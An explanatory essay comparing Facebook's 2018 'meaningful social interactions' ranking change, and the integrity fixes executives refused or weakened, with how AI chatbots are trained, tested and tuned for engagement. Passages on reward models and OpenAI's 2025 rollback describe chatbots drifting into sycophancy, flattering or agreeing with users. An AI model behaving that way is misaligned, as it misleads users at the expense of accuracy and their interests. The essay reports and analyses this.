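# Facebook's choices between integrity and engagement as a precedent for AI chatbots

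## What is being compared, and why?

In 2018 Meta, then also called Facebook, rebuilt the social network's main page, News Feed, around what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of comments, reshares, reactions and similar acts. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave US authorities a large set of internal documents in which Facebook staff describe harm that followed the change and propose ways to reduce it. Executives refused, weakened or delayed some of those proposals because people would have used the product less. Companies that build AI chatbots also measure how much people use their products and test new versions on users before release. Several former insiders, columnists and public officials now argue that these companies are heading for the same choice between reducing harm and increasing use, or have already made it.

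### How Facebook earns money from attention

Facebook is free to use. Advertisers pay Meta to put ads among the posts, so the company has more ad space to sell when more people open the app or stay longer. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 98 per cent. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook or one of its sister apps that September.

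Engagement is the industry's word for what users measurably do with a product, such as opening it, returning, reacting, commenting, sharing or, with a chatbot, continuing a conversation. Whether they were glad afterwards is a separate question and much harder to measure. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, describes users' level of engagement as critical to the company's success and warns that a fall in time spent could reduce advertising revenue.

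Meta also lists there what might lower engagement, including spam, objectionable content and users' worries about safety and well-being. The list also includes decisions by Meta to put longer-term projects ahead of near-term growth, and users' irritation at its efforts to protect the platform's "security and integrity". So by the company's own account, a protective measure may keep users or drive them away, and finding out which requires evidence about that particular measure.

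### What News Feed ranking does

News Feed is a personalised list of posts from friends, groups and pages. Facebook ranks the list by scoring the posts a user could see and placing the highest scores first. Meta says it ranks posts because most people have more waiting than they could browse in one session. Facebook (2021) put the average at more than 1,000 posts per user per day, for over two billion people.

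In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, a short explainer for the public, Adam Mosseri (2018) divided ranking into four elements. The inventory is every post the user could see. Signals are facts that may affect the order, such as how many people have already liked a post. The software uses these signals to make predictions, such as how likely the user is to comment on the post or share it with a friend, and then combines the predictions into one relevancy score. A later account, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, adds three steps. A lightweight model first cuts the inventory to about 500 posts, "integrity processes" hold back problematic content, and a final adjustment stops several videos from appearing in a row.

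Somebody has to decide how much each prediction counts towards the score. In the simplest arrangement the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A certain user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a holiday photo and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on it. For a post about a political quarrel, the chance of each is 10 per cent. If likes and comments both count for one point, the photo ranks first, with 0.32 to the quarrel's 0.20. If a comment counts for five points, the quarrel ranks first, with 0.60 to the photo's 0.40. The user's tastes haven't changed, but an engineer has changed one number, and the quarrel now comes first for everyone with similar predictions. The 2018 rebuilding was largely a change of this kind.

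### Integrity teams, tests and launches

Facebook's integrity teams worked to reduce misinformation, hate, abuse and other harmful content. They could remove a post that broke the rules, or demote it, which left it up but lowered its ranking score so that fewer people saw it. Demotion matters here because much of the material that worried staff broke no rule. In October 2021 Facebook told reporters that more than 40,000 people worked on safety and security, a figure that includes the reviewers who check individual posts. The people who proposed changes to ranking had a different task from those reviewers, because their proposals altered a product that other teams ran.

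Those other teams had goal metrics, numbers that they had to raise and that managers used to judge them. To find out whether a change raises such a number, a company runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some users to the changed version and others to the current one, then compares what the two groups do over the following days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than random noise must come from the change. With a million people in each group, analysts can detect shifts of well under one per cent.

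An integrity team might test demoting posts from a certain class of pages and find that views of debunked stories fall by 10 per cent, comments by 1 per cent, and sessions (Facebook's count of how often users open the app) by 0.2 per cent. People would still have to decide whether that is a good trade. Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Software logs every session, but views of a false story are counted only if fact-checkers have found the story. If a reader believed one of these stories and repeated it to a neighbour outside the experiment, the test would not record the harm.

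Facebook's engineers kept monitoring engagement after they deployed a ranking model, according to a passage by the journalist Karen Hao that downes.ca reproduces. They got notifications every few days when metrics such as likes or comments were down, then worked out the cause and decided whether a model needed retraining. An alert like this is easy to build for comments, but nobody has a comparable one for a slow rise in mistrust between neighbours.

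### How a developer makes a chatbot

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in text containing trillions of words and word fragments. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that can fluently continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering a question.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training software scores them using a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows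 the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the finished chatbot behaves. This is the first real resemblance to News Feed, where engineers also express what they want as weights on a few measurable things.

One common source of reward is a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, while most people can say which of two answers they like better. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. From many thousands of such choices, the reward model learns to give each response a score, *r*, in such a way that the gap between two scores predicts the annotator's pick:

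probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that an annotator would prefer either one. A one-point gap raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to about 73 per cent, and a two-point gap to about 88. Once trained, the model can score any number of responses that no human has read. It also reproduces the annotators' biases. If they tended to choose answers that agreed with them, it will score agreement highly, and a chatbot trained on those scores will drift towards sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

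Developers can also feed users' own behaviour into the process. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Other models predicted what a real user would do next, and the engineers used two of these predictions to select training examples: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. The project's declared goal was engagement. The paper contrasts this with general assistants, whose makers mainly want them to be knowledgeable, helpful, truthful and harmless, so we can't assume that other developers use Meta's method.

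Changing a chatbot's system prompt takes less work than retraining the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. When OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that a new version of ChatGPT flattered people too much, staff changed the system prompt the same night to reduce the flattery. Restoring the older model took about 24 hours more.

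Training also produces more versions than a company can release, so someone has to choose among them. OpenAI describes four kinds of check on a candidate: automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and form an impression, safety tests, and finally an A/B test on a small number of users. The A/B test compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. Meta tested each new character model against the existing one for seven days. At both companies, the people who approve a launch have some precise figures that arrive quickly and some vaguer worries that take longer to emerge.

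### Where the Facebook Papers came from

Frances Haugen says in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021) that she joined Facebook in 2019, led product work on civic misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage. Hao (2021) reports in *Frances Haugen says Facebook’s algorithms are dangerous. Here’s why* that before leaving in May 2021, Haugen combed through Workplace, the company's internal social network, and gathered a wide range of reports and research. She disclosed the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US listed companies, and Congress received redacted copies.

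The Wall Street Journal published the first stories in September 2021, in a series it named the Facebook Files. Haugen identified herself on *60 Minutes* at the start of October and submitted her statement to a Senate subcommittee the same week. Later that month, a consortium of news organisations began publishing its own stories from the redacted copies. NPR was among the outlets that reviewed them, and its summary appears on Michigan Public as *The Facebook Papers*, the name most people now use for the collection.

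Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 documents in the collection, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. It contains research reports, proposals, presentations and staff conversations. The technology site Gizmodo worked with a committee of outside experts to remove private details and released papers in batches between April 2022 and June 2023. The releases in its change log add up to about 180 documents, so outsiders can check many of the originals but far from all. The index gives some idea of how the staff worked. One paper is titled "Integrity Tradeoffs", and another reports how turning off video autoplay affected sessions and meaningful social interactions (MSI).

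According to Hao, Haugen was trying to prove that Facebook had wilfully chosen not to fix its problems, so the documents she collected are not a random sample. They could all be genuine and still leave out the times when the company accepted a fix that hurt its business.

### The comparison as a claim to test

Haugen told the Senate that Facebook repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and public safety, and that it "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". This is a claim about motive, which is hard to establish from memos. It is easier to test the narrower claim that a firm that measures engagement well and harm poorly will reject protective changes that reduce engagement.

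The narrower claim does not require anyone to act in bad faith. A manager who knows precisely how many sessions each proposal would lose, but has only a rough estimate of the harm it would avoid, can reject one proposal after another for reasons that sound respectable each time, and the decisions taken together will still favor engagement.

A case would support the claim if staff had reason to think a change reduced harm, a test found that it also reduced engagement, and the person in charge gave that as the reason for refusing it. The claim would be weaker if Facebook regularly launched protections that reduced engagement, or if most refusals had other causes, such as software that demoted too many innocent posts or a fear of favouring one political party. Haugen's stronger version can be tested by whether executives accepted more fixes once staff could show the harm clearly, as they should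 have if poor measurement was the problem. If they kept refusing when the harm was well documented, then incentives were the main reason, and better measurement would not have helped much.

If the claim also holds for chatbots, developers will reject a candidate model that contradicts users more often, or lets conversations end sooner, in favor of one that pleases them. The exception would be a developer with a measure of harm that it trusts about as much as its usage figures.

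Critics have compared AI chatbots with Facebook or social media more broadly. The economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Her essay, which DT Next reprinted under its original headline, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, is chiefly about what advertising does to a company's promises. A month earlier, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) had linked the resemblance to OpenAI's need for revenue in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, wrote to AI companies that government had been too slow to deal with social media's harm to children and would not repeat the mistake, according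 to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found the passages on sycophancy and engagement highly reminiscent of earlier suits against social media firms. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

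Among these critics, Hitzig is worried about advertising and the attorneys general mostly about children. Deciding whether Facebook's choices are a precedent for what they warn about requires answering three questions separately.

- What happened at Facebook? This concerns which fixes the staff proposed, what the tests found and why executives said no, and the answer depends on how far anyone can trust a leaked record.
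- What is alike in AI development? Here the evidence has to come from the AI companies themselves: what they train their models to do, which figures they consult before a launch, and who wins when a tester's misgivings collide with good usage numbers.
- What differs? News Feed put other people's posts in order, whereas a chatbot composes the reply itself. The money differs too. When OpenAI was preparing its first advertisements, most of its revenue still came from individual subscriptions, as Axios' *OpenAI gets a Meta-style makeover with ads* notes, and a subscriber who chats for an extra hour does not automatically bring in more money.

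## How did Facebook's 2018 ranking change work, and what did it do?

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018 and presented it as a way to improve users' well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that product managers would shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles did people less good than interacting with one another. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), a review of such research published a month earlier, stresses how heavily health and happiness depend on close relationships. Zuckerberg expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but he thought the business would gain in the long run.

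Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained how the change would work in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher in the feed. Posts from friends and family would take priority over posts from Pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and celebrities. Since space in the feed is limited, Pages would reach fewer people, and those whose posts drew few comments or reactions would lose the most reach. Mosseri expected live video to do well because it got six times as many interactions as ordinary video. He also said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

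Inside the company, staff discussed another reason for the change, which was falling engagement. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the leaked documents, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. Posts that people wrote themselves had been declining for years whatever Facebook tried. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect the growing share of video and other professional material.

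One employee gave a more awkward explanation, that ranking itself discouraged personal posts. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes the employee's May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?" The employee argued that if software hides whatever bores you, accepting a friend request from someone you barely know has little downside, but a friend list full of near-strangers is a poor audience for personal news. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

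Facebook's public and private reasons for the change are compatible. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Zuckerberg said little in his announcement about which metrics worried his staff. He offered to accept a drop in time spent on Facebook, which was less of a sacrifice than it sounded because his staff were more worried about comments and original posts, and they hoped the change would increase both.

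### How Facebook scored an interaction

News Feed's managers chose meaningful interactions as their goal in November 2017 and wanted a formula by the end of the year. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, describes how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also estimated how many more original posts each kind of feedback would prompt, using experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments. So the weights reflected partly what users valued and partly what would get them to post again.

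Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the form of the interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that the research looked limited, since the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The resulting scale scored an insulting comment the same as a kind one of the same length.

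For the first half of 2018 the main weights were these:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Short comment | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then adjusted the points for closeness, multiplying them by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

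Press accounts give different weights for comments, but the figures are consistent if a short comment earned 15 points and a significant one 30. Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for a "significant comment". Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report in The Washington Post that even a comment of a single full stop counted as 15 likes until late 2020, and that replies counted for up to 30. A newsletter summary of the leaked weights, *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, gives 15 to 30 points depending on length. Only reshares with enough added material earned 30. The accounts conflict on replies to event invitations, for which Metz reports 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz list a "reply to an invite" at 5 and an "RSVP" at 30. Facebook later revised many of the weights, and by late 2020 an angry reaction counted for nothing.

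### From counting interactions to ranking posts

Facebook used the points to measure News Feed's success. Staff counted the interactions that had taken place, applied the weights and added them up. The total, called meaningful social interactions (MSI), became the goal metric. In an A/B test, a new version of the ranking software did well if its users produced more MSI than the control group.

The software ranks posts by predicting how a user will react, because the user hasn't reacted to them yet. It combines these predictions in a weighted sum. Engineers at Facebook explained in 2021 that they chose a linear sum for simplicity, and that an action the user hardly ever takes then automatically has little effect on the ranking. The weights can differ between people, since some express themselves more by liking than by commenting. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) say in *How Does News Feed Predict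 What You Want to See?* that the aim is long-term value, which the company gauges by asking users whether posts were worth their time.

Neither article gives the values of the weights. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan combined such descriptions with the leaked documents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). His best understanding is that the 2018 system put the metric's weights on the predicted probabilities and then adjusted for closeness. With the points above, the core of the score would be:

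score = closeness × (1 × chance of a like + 5 × chance of a reaction + 15 × chance of a short comment + 30 × chance of a significant comment + …)

Narayanan infers from the closeness term that engineers deliberately wrote in a preference for friends and family, even if it reduced short-term engagement somewhat. If people react more to friends than to brands, the prediction models would learn that without a separate term. If he is right, Zuckerberg's public explanation at least partly described how the software worked.

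### Why a quarrel outscores a family photo

In an invented example, a family photo and a post attacking a plan to close a road to cars each get 84 interactions, all between friends, so they all count in full under the metric.

| Interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | Road post: number | Road post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 60 | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 12 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
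| Plain reshare | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Short comment | 15 | 8 | 120 | 6 | 90 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 4 | 120 | 36 | 1,080 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 150 |
| Total | | 84 | 360 | 84 | 1,457 |

The road post scores about four times as many points as the photo, and three-quarters of its points come from significant comments. Two neighbours who disagree will reply to each other, while people admire a photo once and move on. Ten replies of five or more words are worth as much as 300 likes. Even if the people arguing about the road were all strangers to one another, the post would still score 437 points, more than the photo.

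Ranking applies similar arithmetic to the probabilities that one person will respond to a post in each way. Suppose Maria has a 30 per cent chance of liking the photo, 10 per cent of adding a reaction, 4 per cent of leaving a short comment and 1 per cent of leaving a significant one. The photo scores 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.70. For the road post, she has a 5 per cent chance of a like, 10 per cent of a reaction, 2 per cent of a short comment, 6 per cent of a significant comment and 1 per cent of a significant reshare. It scores 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 1.80 + 0.30 = 2.95.

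If the road post comes from someone who only shares a group with Maria, the closeness factor halves its score to about 1.48 and the photo ranks first. If a friend of hers reshares it, the post keeps its full score of 2.95 and ranks above the photo. The closeness factor therefore protected her from strangers' arguments, but much less from those her friends reshared.

In the system that Facebook's engineers described in 2021, a post that a user had already seen became eligible for their feed again if it had since started an interesting conversation among their friends. An argument that runs all evening is more likely to return this way than a photo.

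### Downstream MSI

The score described so far depends only on what Maria might do. Facebook added another term, downstream MSI, for what other people might do after her. This term raised a post in her feed if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* was a test of ways to slow inflammatory posts in countries at risk of violence. The leaked plan for it treats "Downstream Share MSI" as a separate model that engineers could remove from ranking, but also lists MSI, along with sessions, among the "core growth metrics" that staff would watch during the test. So Facebook used the name MSI both for a total it wanted to increase and for part of the ranking system that increased it.

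Facebook hasn't published the exact calculation, but in a simplified version, the downstream term is the chance that Maria reshares a post multiplied by the points her reshare would go on to earn. If she has a 1 per cent chance of resharing the road post, and the resulting argument among her friends and their friends would earn 400 points, the term adds 4 points. That is more than the 2.95 points from everything she might do herself. The post could therefore appear at the top of her feed even if it barely interests her, because she might pass it on to people who would argue about it.

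Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 a data scientist drew attention to "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. The data scientist warned that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them. In early tests, reducing the downstream term in the ranking formula for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

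### Why demotions could fail

A demotion cut a post's score by 50 to 90 per cent, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. That was enough to move most posts down the feed. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred points, so halving a score of 400 would drop the post below posts that scored 250 or 300.

In 2019 a data scientist discovered that posts' scores had no upper limit. A few reached as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, and cutting it by 90 per cent leaves 100 million, both still far above 400. To bring such a post below 300, Facebook would have had to cut its score by more than 99.9999 per cent. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

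The simple formula can't produce scores this high. Even if Maria were certain to perform every action in the table of weights, her total would be little more than 100 points, so the working system must have contained much larger boosts. Facebook let the weight for live video go as high as 600 times because it wanted people to adopt the format. Staff later linked that boost to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos, and Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Downstream MSI may also have produced very high scores, since there is no obvious limit to how many people can join an argument further along the chain.

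Demotion failed worst for posts that scored so high that almost everybody would see them. In Narayanan's simulations of a simplified network, making users 10 per cent less likely to see a viral post barely changed its reach, while making them 20 per cent less likely cut its reach tenfold. This suggests that a modest demotion can stop a post from spreading, but only if it moves the post down the feed. The system could fail without anyone at Facebook preferring engagement to safety. One group of engineers had added boosts, another had added penalties, and for years apparently no one checked whether the penalties were large enough.

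### What Facebook measured afterwards

The change did much of what Facebook's managers wanted on the measures that had worried them in 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.

Metz describes an even more favourable research note from November 2019. It reports that during 2018 MSI increased likes and comments between users, daily use, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Time in the feed could have risen while total time on Facebook fell, for instance if people watched less video elsewhere on the site, but the two reports don't show whether that happened.

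Zuckerberg also reported a drop of roughly 5 per cent in total time spent. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) dates this drop to the last quarter of 2017, after Facebook had changed its video recommendations, so the January ranking change did not cause it. Daily users rose slightly over the same period, from 1.37 to 1.4 billion.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 to detect gaps between engagement and satisfaction, and many users felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Users did benefit from seeing more posts from close connections, which were more trustworthy and which they found more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the heavy emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. People commented more than they otherwise would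 have, even though many of them liked their feeds less.

The change even reduced usage in some countries. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and concluded that more recommended video would make up the loss. By the end of September, they had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019, the ranking team decided that pursuing MSI no longer helped to increase sessions and that ranking public content was a better strategy. The 2018 change was supposed to reduce video and public content, but Facebook was willing to bring them back within months when daily use was at stake.

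*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), a study by outside researchers, compares three large platform changes, made in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and finds that the 2018 one altered the make-up of users' feeds the most. It filtered out many non-political posts from Pages that drew little engagement. Political posts probably survived because people argue about them. Politics could therefore take up a larger share of a feed even if nobody wrote more about it.

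Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, used Meta's monthly counts of views and shares of news links from 2017 to 2019, broken down by users' political leaning. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, shared articles became much more likely to reach people with politics similar to the sharer's than to reach others, and Shaw's measure of this clustering rose by 117 per cent. Among widely shared American outlets, unreliable ones gained engagement relative to reliable ones. People also became more likely to share the stories they saw from outlets on their own political side.

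Shaw's argument depends on timing, so another event in early 2018 could have caused part of the shift, although comparisons with engagement outside Facebook make that less likely. The finding that shared articles became more divisive is less certain because a language model estimated how divisive each article was. These results don't show whether anyone's political opinions changed.

### How publishers and parties adapted

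Publishers lost traffic, as Mosseri had warned. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 12 per cent at ABC News and 46 per cent at Breitbart compared with the previous six months, according to Comscore figures that Hagey and Horwitz cite. The local-news site Topix lost 53 per cent.

That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was now doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. News videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

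The weights make Peretti's complaint easy to believe, because even if all 16,000 comments had been short and between strangers, they would have earned 72,000 points. Peretti had a commercial interest in getting the ranking changed, but Facebook's staff found similar patterns. In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher showed that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and found the same problem across 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher expected some publishers to profit from this "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing" and others to resist the temptation. A 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages.

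Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

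These are recollections and estimates by people who may have been glad to blame an algorithm for their own behaviour. Some of the figures from that time also have other explanations. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but a bitter constitutional crisis could have caused that rise on its own. The complaints are more convincing together, because publishers and parties with different interests and in different countries described the same incentive, and the published ranking weights would create it.

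An ordinary A/B test is badly suited to detecting this kind of harm. When a party makes its posts nastier, users with the new ranking and users with the old one both see them, so comparing the two groups misses the change. Narayanan points out that such experiments assume each user behaves independently, which is false when the harm is to a whole society. Facebook instead learned from interviews and complaints that parties had changed what they wrote.

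### What Facebook said in reply

When the Journal published its findings in September 2021, Facebook defended the change. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. It also mentioned new tests to reduce political content. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. She said Facebook had run three tests of the new scale, at various strengths, on some users before launching it.

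Facebook's researchers thought the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to be more hostile. The company's statement that political division has older causes is right, but it doesn't address this narrower claim. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting the researchers' claim. He said any optimisation gets "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track those down.

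James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, gave a more sympathetic account. He told the Journal that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. That is a plausible explanation for the launch, since staff put the formula together in about a month. It explains the later decisions less well, because by the end of 2018 Facebook had the user surveys, Peretti's email and the memo on outrage.

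## Which fixes did Facebook reject, and for what reasons?

By 2019 Facebook's integrity staff were proposing fixes as well as describing the harm. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes employees' frustration at often having to show that a fix would neither anger powerful partisans nor slow Facebook's growth. Engagement was one of several reasons for rejecting fixes. Facebook turned down some proposals over growth and others, by the staff's account, over politics. A few met doubts about whether they would work or whom they would hurt by mistake. Facebook did launch many of these fixes, but in a weaker form, in a few places, or a year or more after staff first asked for them.

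### Fixes that cost engagement

The clearest record of a refusal concerns downstream MSI, the ranking term for what happens further along a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook cut the term back for civic and health posts, and the integrity team wanted to do the same for all other posts. One argument was that in many countries at risk of violence, the software meant to recognise civic posts missed a lot of them, so the fix didn't reach those posts.

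Anna Stepanov, who led the team, took the idea and several others to Zuckerberg and described the meeting in an April 2020 memo to colleagues. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote, according to Hagey and Horwitz. She said he was open to testing the change, but wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition was harder to meet than it sounds, because Facebook used downstream MSI to raise the MSI total, and removing it would probably lower that total. The total included hostile comments, so if the change prevented a quarrel, Facebook would count that as a loss.

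Zuckerberg's decision held for well over a year. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering, said the company had concluded that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. His reasoning resembled the integrity team's argument from 2020, although the company was also responding to surveys in which users asked for less politics.

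In what appears to be the same April 2020 meeting, staff asked Zuckerberg to back work against "manufactured virality", which means building a page's audience by copying posts that have already gone viral elsewhere. According to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*, pages that did this got 19 per cent of all views of page content but 64 per cent of views of misinformation from pages, so a view of one of them was between seven and eight times as likely to be of misinformation as a view of any other page. Staff told Zuckerberg that demoting the pages would not reduce how often people logged in or how many likes they gave, though some researchers noted that MSI might fall.

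After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, the team "deprioritized" the plan in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told TIME that researchers did pursue the idea, that their initial results showed no significant impact, and that they were free to continue. The stated reason was doubt about the benefit, with no mention of engagement. In the same meeting, Zuckerberg approved several other proposals, including one to demote posts for individual users based on their own feedback. This suggests that his condition about MSI did not come from a general objection to demotions.

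In another case the team backed down before any executive had to refuse. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that they were more likely to call a post bad if it had a large audience. Engineers and data scientists then trained a model to predict the probability that users would call a post bad, and tested demoting high-scoring posts in experiments named "P(Bad for the World)". Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often.

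In its summary, a copy of which Roose and colleagues reviewed, the team wrote that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." Because of that decrease, the team ran a second experiment that demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved the second version in 2020.

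In its summary, the team called the results good with one exception, and it redesigned the demotion to remove that exception. The team could also see the harm, since the model was built on users' own verdicts. A defender of the decision could argue that sessions measure something users want. Someone may call a post about a massacre bad for the world and still be glad to have seen it, and if people open an app less often, it may have become less useful to them. The team did not make this argument in its summary.

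Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. His denial is compatible with the team's summary, because the effect on sessions can be the deciding factor between two versions of a demotion without being the only one considered.

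A researcher working alone reached a similar conclusion after trying News Feed without video autoplay. As Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin summarise the resulting paper in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, the change might be good for users' well-being in the abstract but would be "difficult" to introduce widely, because MSI would drop immediately and Facebook would lose longer sessions.

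### Project Daisy and the price of hidden likes

Facebook and Instagram also tested a prototype, called Project Daisy, that hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the likes on their own. The aim was to relieve teenagers who worried about how their posts compared with everyone else's. One participant in the testing liked being the only person who would notice if a post "flopped". According to internal documents, the company also wanted to improve its reputation by signalling that it cared about well-being.

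*Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs the project from the leaked documents. Instagram tested the feature extensively, but Facebook tested it only in Australia. The figures below show changes relative to users without the feature, with margins of error.

| Measure | Instagram | Facebook (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.23% (± 2.29) |
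| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (± 0.19) | −0.29% (± 0.27) |
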